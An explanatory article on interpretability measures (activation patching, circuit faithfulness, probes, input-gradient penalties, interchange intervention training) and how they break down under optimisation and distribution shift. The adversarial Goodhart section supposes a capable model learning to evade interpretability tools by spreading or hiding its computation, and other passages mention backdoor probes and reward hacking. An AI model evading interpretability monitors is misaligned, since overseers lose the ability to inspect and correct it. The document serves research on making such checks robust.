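# Interpretability measures as training targets and stopping criteria, and how they fail under distribution shift

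## Circuits, activation patching and the two ways to use them in training

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. A developer can learn a good deal about a language model by giving it prompts and reading the replies, but mechanistic work examines the intermediate numbers the network produces on the way to a reply and tries to establish which of them matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

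Researchers do most interpretability work on finished models. Some of this work yields an interpretability measure, a number that should indicate how the model produces its output, and developers can also use this number during training. They can make it a training target, which training pushes up or down, or a stopping criterion, which ends training or picks one saved version of the model when the number meets a condition. These uses are appealing because two networks can give identical answers on a test for different internal reasons, and those reasons may decide what each network does on inputs that the test left out. However, a measure that describes a network well may stop doing so once training has optimized it.

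### Activations, checkpoints and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are the same for every prompt once training is finished. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular prompt.

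In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, two kinds of component produce the activations. Attention heads mainly move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many interpretability experiments use, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP.

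Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A developer who keeps a series of checkpoints can compute an interpretability measure on each one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects labelled prompts (true and false statements, for example), runs the model on them and stores the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token position. The researcher then fits a direction w and an offset b so that the sign of w·h + b matches the labels, leaving the model unchanged. Probes can be very good detectors. Barez and colleagues describe one that separated the triggered from the untriggered state of a model with a hidden backdoor, with an AUROC above 99% (a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 50%). The examples used to fit it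 contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. One way to test whether it does is to subtract from h its component along w, which removes what the probe reads, and then continue the forward pass. If behaviour gets worse, the information mattered, but we can conclude little if behaviour doesn't change, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

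### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Because it is an intervention, it gives causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot give.

The usual illustration is indirect object identification, a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right continuation is "John". A simple algorithm can find it by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Replacing the second "Mary" with "John" gives a second prompt with the same length and grammar, but the right continuation is now "Mary".

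Researchers usually score the output by the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure that takes three runs of the model. The figures below are invented for the example.

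1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of its components. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the prompt with the swapped name. It now favours "Mary", and the logit difference is −3.0.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the swapped prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as normal. Suppose the logit difference comes out at −1.5.

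Patching this head moved the output 1.5 of the 6.0 units between the corrupted and the clean run, so its normalised effect is 0.25. A value of 0 means that patching made no difference, and 1 means that it completely restored the clean answer. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows where in the model the behaviour is located.

The results of patching depend on how the second input is made. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the model's numerical encoding of the key word, instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods and found that they picked out different sets of heads. With noise, one head that helps with the task by signalling that a name has occurred before appeared to hurt performance. They suspect that noise puts the network into internal states that don't occur in ordinary use, but they call their evidence tentative.

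### Circuits and the three ablations

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. If the model is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges at the level of heads and MLPs. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the John and Mary task contains 26 attention heads and mainly follows the algorithm above. At the second "Mary", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. At the end of the prompt, other heads use that signal to steer attention away from "Mary". A third group, the name movers, then attends to "John" and copies it to the output.

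To test such a claim, a researcher has to run the circuit without the rest of the model. The circuit's components still take inputs from components outside it, so the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, replacing each activation there with a value that no longer carries the information in question. Three choices of value are common.

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt, such as the one with the swapped name. This is activation patching in the opposite direction. The model receives the clean prompt, and activations from the corrupted run overwrite everything outside the circuit, so information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

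Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes what varies among them.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

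Which circuit performs a task depends on the type of ablation chosen. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with a toy transformer that was compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. One of its connections carries no useful information except each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves that information intact and the connection looks dispensable. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection then belongs in the circuit.

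### Two faithfulness scores

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces what the full model does. The normalised score places the circuit on a scale between an empty circuit, with everything ablated, and the full model. Write m for the performance metric (say, the logit difference averaged over many prompts), M for the full model and C for the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

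Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.6 for the circuit being tested. The score is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86. The circuit therefore recovers about 86% of the gap in logit difference between the empty circuit and the full model.

The figure of 0.2 is plausible for mean ablation over sentences with unrelated names, where nothing favours either "John" or "Mary". With resampling from the swapped prompt, an empty circuit reproduces the corrupted run, and its logit difference might be −3.0. If the circuit still reached 2.6, its score would be 5.6 / 6.0, or 0.93. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used.

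Real circuits vary far more than this. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, m(C) / m(M), and recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable settings and obtained some scores above 100% and some below 0%. A score above 100% is less odd than it sounds. GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the right name, and a circuit that left them out would beat the full model at the task while describing it less well. Averages can also mislead. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and on a few prompts the score ran to tens of thousands of percent. (A ratio of this kind explodes when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.)

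The other common score compares whole probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the circuit's distribution Q over the next token departs from the full model's distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

The KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they differ. Some papers, including *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), report it directly, so lower means more faithful. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) rescales it as f = 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. If the divergence is 0.3 for the circuit and 2.0 with every edge cut, f is 0.85.

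The two scores can conflict. If a circuit lowered the logits of "John" and "Mary" by the same amount, its logit-difference score would stay perfect even if a third word became the most likely continuation, but its KL score would fall. However, the KL score also falls for deviations unrelated to choosing between the names.

High faithfulness also doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the circuit. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over the copying only after the regular name movers are ablated. Shi and colleagues devised three strict tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it removes the ability, and whether it has no superfluous edges. The John and Mary circuit passed none of them, although Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits they examined are far from random subnetworks. The worse of two circuits can even have the higher faithfulness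 score.

### A loss term, a reward or a rule for stopping

An interpretability measure can be used as a training target, through either the loss or a reward, or as a stopping criterion. These three uses put different amounts of optimisation pressure on the measure, meaning they differ in how thoroughly training searches for ways to improve it.

The loss is the number that training reduces. A developer who wants a model to do its task and also to have a faithful circuit C could train on

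total loss = task loss + λ × (1 − faithfulness of C)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. A patched run consists of the same differentiable operations as an ordinary run, so gradients can flow back through it. At each step, the gradient indicates for every weight which way to move it, and by how much relative to the others, in order to improve the score. GPT-2 small has more than a hundred million weights. If any combination of small changes raises the score without making the circuit a better account of the model, the gradient will point along it as readily as along the change that the developer had in mind.

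When the measure is a reward, the learner tries something, receives a score and makes high-scoring choices more likely. Gradients still update the learner, but they do not pass through the measure. Khadka used faithfulness in this way. His agent starts with 3,000 candidate edges in GPT-2 small and removes them in batches. After each cut, one patched run measures the new faithfulness. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and drops steeply if faithfulness falls below a set target.

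Khadka trained only the search procedure and kept GPT-2 small frozen. This limits the possible damage, because a search can end in a bad description of the model, whereas training the model on the same score can also change the computation the score was meant to describe. Khadka still checked for reward hacking by testing whether the circuits contained the heads earlier researchers had found by hand, whether the behaviour collapsed without the circuit, and whether random circuits of the same size failed.

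With a stopping or selection rule, the developer trains the model on some other objective, computes the measure on the checkpoints and uses it to choose which one to keep. Training never updates the weights to improve the score, so selection can favour a flaw in the measure only if some candidate already shows it, and the pressure grows slowly with the number of candidates. Khadka also used selection. On behaviours new to the agent, he ran the frozen agent a few times and kept the most faithful circuit.

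Other things being equal, a loss term puts the most optimisation pressure on the measure and selection puts the least, but other things are often not equal. A loss term with a small λ over a short run may exert less pressure than a reward over a long one. A developer who checks the measure, adjusts the training recipe and retrains fifty times is optimising the measure by hand, even if the loss doesn't include it.

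### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which something is trained or measured and the data on which it is used. Even a small difference can affect interpretability measures. Miller and colleagues found that, even within the 15 templates Wang and colleagues used to build their sentences, the circuit scored systematically higher when the opening clause said "Mary and John" than when it said "John and Mary", with Mary the giver in both cases. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit validated on curated cases may compute something different, or only part of the behaviour, on other inputs. They add that a monitor built on internal features does not raise an error when those features stop tracking the concept.

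Training on internals causes a further shift, because the same prompt produces different activations as the weights change. After a thousand more steps, a probe fitted on an early checkpoint is being applied to a network it was not fitted to.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In a Goodhart failure, a measure loses its link with the goal once someone uses the measure to optimise or select. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

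Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. Suppose a researcher scores many candidate circuits on twenty prompts and keeps the best. Part of the winner's lead is luck, so its score will tend to fall on new prompts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and the severity of the problem depends on how that discrepancy is distributed. The effect is very weak if the distribution is normal, but if it is a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal among the top scorers. A single prompt with an extreme score, like those Miller and colleagues found, could lift a mediocre circuit to the top of a ranking based on average percentages, though such scores do not establish a power law.

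In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation held. Consider a probe for truthfulness, fitted on the activations of ordinary text. Training that raises the probe's reading may push activations much further along the direction w than any labelled example. The probe still returns a very confident value there, but no data support it. *Embedded Agency* likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

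Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with a goal but does not influence it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. A probe can fail in the same way when it reads information that the model contains but does not use. Training may change that information until the probe gives the desired reading, without changing the model's behaviour.

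Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the measure. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn to evade interpretability tools by spreading a computation over many components or hiding information in entangled representations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak for such strategies and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Gradient descent on a probe's output can also produce an encoding that the probe misses without any agent intending it, so the two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice.

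An interpretability measure used for training or selection may stop tracking behaviour once someone has optimised it, or on data where nobody computed it. These failures can occur separately. A circuit that nobody optimised may fail to explain the model's behaviour on a new sentence template, and a probe may work on new topics until someone trains against it. To detect either failure, an experimenter needs a test of behaviour that played no part in the training or selection. They also need a comparison run without the measure, since a model can improve for reasons unrelated to its internals.

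## Training on input attributions, and the link with adversarial training

An input attribution scores each part of an input by how strongly it affects the model's output. For an image, the parts are usually pixels. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also produce them for the pixels with little extra compute, so researchers trained on attributions some years before they tried training on activation patching.

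Training data can support a wrong rule. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients and learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, but only because the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care. A hospital that relied on the model would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

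### The gradient penalty and the decoy digits

Ross and colleagues' method starts with a person marking what should not matter. The mask A has the value 1 where feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The network then trains on

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the probability p of the correct class rises (y is 1 for that class and 0 for the others). The second term sums the log-probabilities over the classes and takes the gradient of that sum with respect to each input feature. It keeps only the gradients for features marked irrelevant and squares them, so the loss grows when the network is sensitive to those features. The third term keeps the weights θ small. The method shrinks irrelevant gradients but does not try to enlarge relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance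 how large a relevant gradient should be.

The best-known test uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the patch's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so it identified the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. Their small network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on ordinary MNIST, compared with 99.6% and 55% with the patches. When they masked the patches and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to 96%.

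This is good evidence, because the test measured behaviour on shifted data and did not involve the penalty. The conditions were favourable, though, because the experimenters knew where the shortcut was and masked it in every training image. Masking every image may matter less than knowing where the shortcut is. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a variant in which patches in all four corners cut accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Feedback on 189 training images, about 0.4% of the set, brought accuracy back to within 1.7 points of the original level.

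Ross and colleagues also tried to do this without a person marking the irrelevant pixels. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second network with that mask, and repeated the process. On the decoy digits, one repetition recovered the baseline accuracy. In some cases, however, the last networks in the series began to use the patches again, so a person still has to examine the networks and choose one.

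Developers normally choose the λ₁ that gives the highest accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same decoys, this favours a network that relies on the patch. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size, where they found the highest test accuracy. With a far larger λ₁, the network performed no better than chance.

### Adding the same function to every logit

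Ross and colleagues regard input gradients as necessarily faithful to the model. A gradient is indeed a true fact about whichever output it describes, but some outputs can change without any change in what the model predicts. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a short proof. The formula that turns logits f into probabilities is the softmax:

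pᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp g(x). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same for every input. However, the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a classifier tells 3s from 7s purely by the brightness s of a patch, with a logit of 2s for "3" and −2s for "7". Subtracting 2s from both gives 0 and −4s. The difference is still 4s, so the predictions are identical, but the gradient of the "3" logit with respect to the patch has dropped from 2 to 0. A penalty on that gradient would be at its minimum even though the network uses only the patch. Training could easily find this solution, since adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix produces such a shift.

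Log-probabilities do not have this problem. Because log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp fⱼ, the gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding g contributes ∇g to the first part and Σⱼ pⱼ ∇g to the second, and these cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the gradient of log p for "3" is 4(1 − p) both before and after the shift.

Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, and summing them over classes also matters. With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and z the first logit minus the second. The gradient of log p alone is (1 − p)∇z, which shrinks toward zero as the network becomes confident in the first class. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p)∇z, which stays close to ∇z in magnitude when the network is confident in either class. This gradient vanishes at p = 0.5, so the penalty does not constrain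 examples on which the network is undecided.

A gradient also describes only how the network responds very close to one input. The gradient with respect to the patch can be zero at every training image while the network still responds to the patch on images in between. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* with a network that has two inputs and should ignore the second. Under the gradient penalty, the decision boundary ran parallel to the second axis at the training points but curved between them. It straightened only when they also forced the whole network to be very smooth, which can reduce accuracy.

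### Text classifiers that satisfied the penalty

Experiments can test whether training exploits such gaps. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with an extra loss term that pushed its attributions towards the words a person would give as the reason. In one version, the attributions were the top layer's attention to each word, and their agreement with the human choice of words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100.

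Ferreira and colleagues then computed other attributions that the loss had not targeted. The score for one went from 58.5 to 58.4, and for another from 59.0 to 64.5. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that agreement had improved only at the top of the model. The model had apparently kept relying on other words in its lower layers, which the loss did not affect. This is a Goodhart failure, in which the targeted measure rose by 43 points with little sign that the model had changed what it relied on.

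The same models did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews. On one outside collection, the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer of the fifteen training runs went badly. Anyone who checked only the targeted attribution and the accuracy would have concluded that the method worked as intended.

A stricter version used an attribution that follows attention through all the layers, and it required the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value attainable. This version was harder to game, and the untargeted attributions moved as well, one from 57.5 to 81.3. But performance fell by about two points on each of the four outside collections. The words that people would cite were apparently not the ones that generalise best, so the target here was wrong as well as easy to game. Ferreira and colleagues tested one pretrained model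 on one kind of task, and the result may not carry over to cases like the decoy digits, where no one disputes which region is irrelevant.

### Adversarial training and readable gradients

Another approach leaves attributions alone and constrains the model's outputs on altered inputs. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier err. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the total change δ now exceeds a limit ε, scales it back. It repeats this several times. Adversarial training runs the search on the training images and updates the weights on the results:

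min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

A first-order approximation links adversarial training to the gradient penalty. For a small change δ, L(x + δ) is about L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL, so the worst δ of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖. Adversarial training therefore shrinks input gradients much as the penalty would if the mask covered every pixel. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) points out that many attacks use raw input gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already penalised gradients across the whole input and found that the networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. People also rated the remaining errors as more legitimate.

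In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. When they let the search for adversarial examples make much larger changes, the images from adversarially trained networks resembled another class, while those from ordinary networks just looked noisy. They called these experiments "only exploratory". Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a different way of making classifiers robust. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, cautions that most of this evidence consists of pictures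 that researchers judged by eye.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse, whether training a network to have readable gradients makes it robust. They added a loss term that turned the gradient of each class's logit towards a target direction, and they never trained on perturbed images. Some targets came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Others pointed from the current image towards a picture of the target class. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked the networks with perturbations of length up to 0.5.

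| Training method (ResNet-18) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient targets from one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Gradient targets from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% |

This loss acts on logit gradients, and the network cannot satisfy it with a shared shift g alone, because g moves the gradients of all ten classes by the same amount while the targets for those classes point in different directions.

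### What readable gradients reveal about a model's reasons

Ganz and colleagues successfully used attributions as a training target. Optimising the gradients made the network more robust on a test that played no part in training, and stronger optimisation increased the robustness further. But the test only measured resistance to small changes in images from a familiar dataset, and a network that relies on a shortcut could also have that resistance. Targets taken from one arbitrary picture per class gave most of the benefit, so it is hard to believe that the network had learned to classify images for the reasons a person would.

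The finding of Tsipras and colleagues has a similar limit. They analyse an artificial task in which one strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time and many weak features together give it more than 99% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way uses the weak features, and a small perturbation of each is enough to reverse them. An adversarially trained model relies on the strong feature instead. Adversarial training therefore changes which features the model uses, but it selects features that survive small perturbations, whether or not they are relevant to the task, and these could include a hospital tag on a chest X-ray.

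Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training against some kinds of perturbation increased reliance on spurious features in a linear model with separate relevant and spurious features. The model could then perform worse when the spurious correlation changed in the test data.

Inferring how a network decides from its gradient map is risky in any case. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that on images made of two blocks, only one of them informative, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look structured because the logits encode, as a side effect, what images of each class tend to look like. When they trained a network to improve this implicit model of the data, its gradients became more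 readable. A clear gradient map may therefore reflect what the network has learned about how a class looks, and only partly how it decides between classes.

### Worst-case changes inside the mask

Heo and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their version of adversarial training searches for the worst change to only the pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. The mask tells the model which features should not matter, information that ordinary adversarial training lacks. The search also covers a neighbourhood around each input, whereas the gradient is measured only at the input itself.

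Heo and colleagues tested the combination of a gradient penalty and worst-case search on a harder version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half the image and can appear on either side. On test images with misleading decoys, accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 67.6% with the worst-case search and 96.9% with both methods together. From the gradients, they inferred that the penalty had made the model less sensitive to both the decoy and the digit. Worst-case training had kept the model sensitive to the digit but had not fully suppressed its response to the decoy, probably because half an image allows too many possible changes to search.

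The gains were smaller on photographs of skin lesions, where about half the harmless lesions in the data have a coloured patch beside them. An ordinary network recognised 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch and 79.6% of the cancers. The gradient penalty raised recognition of these harmless lesions to 67.1% but lowered recognition of cancers to 63.2%, which is a poor trade-off for a cancer test. The combined method recognised 69.6% of these harmless lesions and 70.4% of the cancers.

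### Explanation-guided training in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have largely moved away from penalising plain input gradients, but no replacement has become standard. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), a method designed for distribution shift, uses Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap computed from a network's internal activations and their gradients. It argues that many input-gradient methods act as edge detectors and show the structure of the image more than what the network has learned. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM gives diffuse regions, may highlight the background and can mislead training. In its comparison, training with ordinary attribution maps brought only limited gains over conventional training, since the maps show which regions support a prediction but not whether changing those regions would change the prediction. It therefore builds its training examples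 from regions where changes do alter the decision.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines attribution and perturbation and tests the method on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections with the same five classes. When trained on one collection and tested on another, the method scored 38.2% and the runner-up 34.2%. With a different training collection, the scores were 67.7% and 64.4%. The method does improve accuracy on shifted data, but 38% is still poor for five classes. The paper credits the gains to reliance on causally relevant features. Accuracy alone cannot establish that, because Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers also improved on new data while most of their attributions stayed the same.

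Other recent work trains for consistency, so that a model's attributions stay the same when the image or the data distribution changes. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reviews several such methods and notes that the closest earlier ones still take their supervision from local gradients or activations. Consistency is also a weaker requirement than relevance, since a network that relies on the hospital tag in every X-ray has consistent attributions. The strongest results for training on attributions still come from cases like the decoy digits, where someone knows the shortcut beforehand and can mark it. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* acknowledges that holding explanations constant may make a model less able to adapt if the features that cause a label differ widely between domains.

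## Activation patching as a loss: interchange intervention training

A loss on attributions constrains how a network's output responds to its input, but not the intermediate computation. Interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022), constrains that computation by applying activation patching during training. It swaps in activations from another input and penalises any output that differs from what a hypothesised algorithm predicts for the corresponding swap.

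### From a small program to a loss

Suppose a network should learn to add three numbers, and the developer wants it to do so as (a + b) + c.

1. The developer writes a causal model, a small program whose intermediate values have names. Here it computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c.
2. The developer assigns each named value to a part of the network. S might go to a block of 20 neurons in the second layer.
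3. Training picks two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6). In the program, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so putting the source's S into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. Activation patching makes the same swap in the network by putting the block's activations from the source run into the base run.
4. The loss penalises the difference between the network's output and 12.

A network that adds perfectly can still fail this test. If it computes the whole sum inside the block and reads its answer from there, the swap produces 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. If it does not use the block, the answer stays at 6. With squared error, the losses are 9 and 36.

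The combined loss has one term for ordinary answers and one for swaps:

L = λ₁ Σ_b ℓ( N(b), y_b ) + λ₂ Σ_(b,s) ℓ( N(b, block from s), C(b, S from s) )

N is the network, C is the causal model, y_b is the right answer for input b, and ℓ is a measure of error such as squared error or cross-entropy. If the causal model has several named values, the second sum also runs over them. Gradients flow back through both the base and source runs, so each run contributes to the update of the weights below the block.

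Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two internal values, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The value h₁ is meant to represent the program's x₁, and h₂ its x₂. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, false). Replacing the base's x₁ with the source's makes both of the program's values true, so the program outputs "true". The matching swap of h₁ in the network gives a sum of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

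Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which it agrees with the program, is 81.25%. One training update raised it to 100%. No ordinary input produces the pair (0.45, 0.5), so the swaps also train the network on internal states it would otherwise never enter.

### What zero loss guarantees

Suppose ℓ is never negative and is zero only when the network's answer matches the program's. If the sum is zero, every term must be zero, so for every base, source and named value in the sum, the swap in the network gives the same answer as the swap in the program. If the sum covers all possible pairs of inputs, the program is what researchers call a causal abstraction of the network. The guarantee includes ordinary behaviour, because the swap changes nothing when the base and the source are the same input.

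The guarantee is narrow. In Geiger and colleagues' formulation, each swap replaces one named value, so zero loss does not show what happens when two values change at once. Zero loss also constrains the block's effect on the output but reveals little about how the block stores S. A block that stored a and b separately and left the addition to later layers would pass every test above.

In practice, developers sample pairs of inputs instead of computing the full sum. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. Cross-entropy also never reaches exactly zero with finite logits. Geiger and colleagues do not expect a zero loss and instead report interchange intervention accuracy on sampled pairs.

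The proof does not cover inputs outside the sum. Suppose training uses only the digits 0 to 5, so S never exceeds 10, and the network contains a unit that computes max(0, S − 10) and adds it to the answer. The unit outputs zero on every training input and in every training swap, so the loss is zero and there is no gradient to remove the unit. But for the input (7, 8, 1), the network outputs 21 instead of 16. Whether a network trained this way generalises is therefore an empirical question.

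### Digits in new positions

Geiger and colleagues' clearest test uses images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the right answer. If it is between 0 and 3, the answer is the digit at the top right. If it is 4, 5 or 6, the answer is at the bottom left, and otherwise it is at the bottom right. The training set leaves out every image with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and it also excludes certain digits from the two bottom positions. The test images include these missing combinations of digit and position.

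The causal model identifies the four digits and follows the pointer. Geiger and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard image network, and assigned each digit to the quarter of an early layer directly above it. They compared interchange training with two alternatives that use the same knowledge. One trains linear probes to predict each digit from its quarter of the layer and also uses the probes' loss to update the network's weights. The other swaps quarters of the images and uses the causal model to compute the new labels.

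| Training | Correct answers, training | Correct answers, test | Swaps matched, training | Swaps matched, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Probe loss | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Swapped image quarters | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, same position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, any position | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
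| Interchange, any position, plus probe loss | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

The network trained with same-position swaps matched the program on more training swaps than any other network, but it failed almost completely on the test. Same-position swaps can only move a top-right digit to the top right of another image, so the later layers never train on a 1 there. If swaps can also cross positions, they can move the activations for a 1 from the pointer's corner to the top right. This trains the layers above the swap on the combinations that the training images lack, which probably explains most of the jump from 0.1% to 93.9%.

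Swapping parts of the images supplied similar combinations and reached 90.9% without any loss on activations. The advantage of intervening inside the network was therefore about three points in this test. The advantage may be small because the assigned layer is so early that patching a quarter of it is like pasting in a quarter of another image. Geiger and colleagues tried layers nearer the output and found them ineffective.

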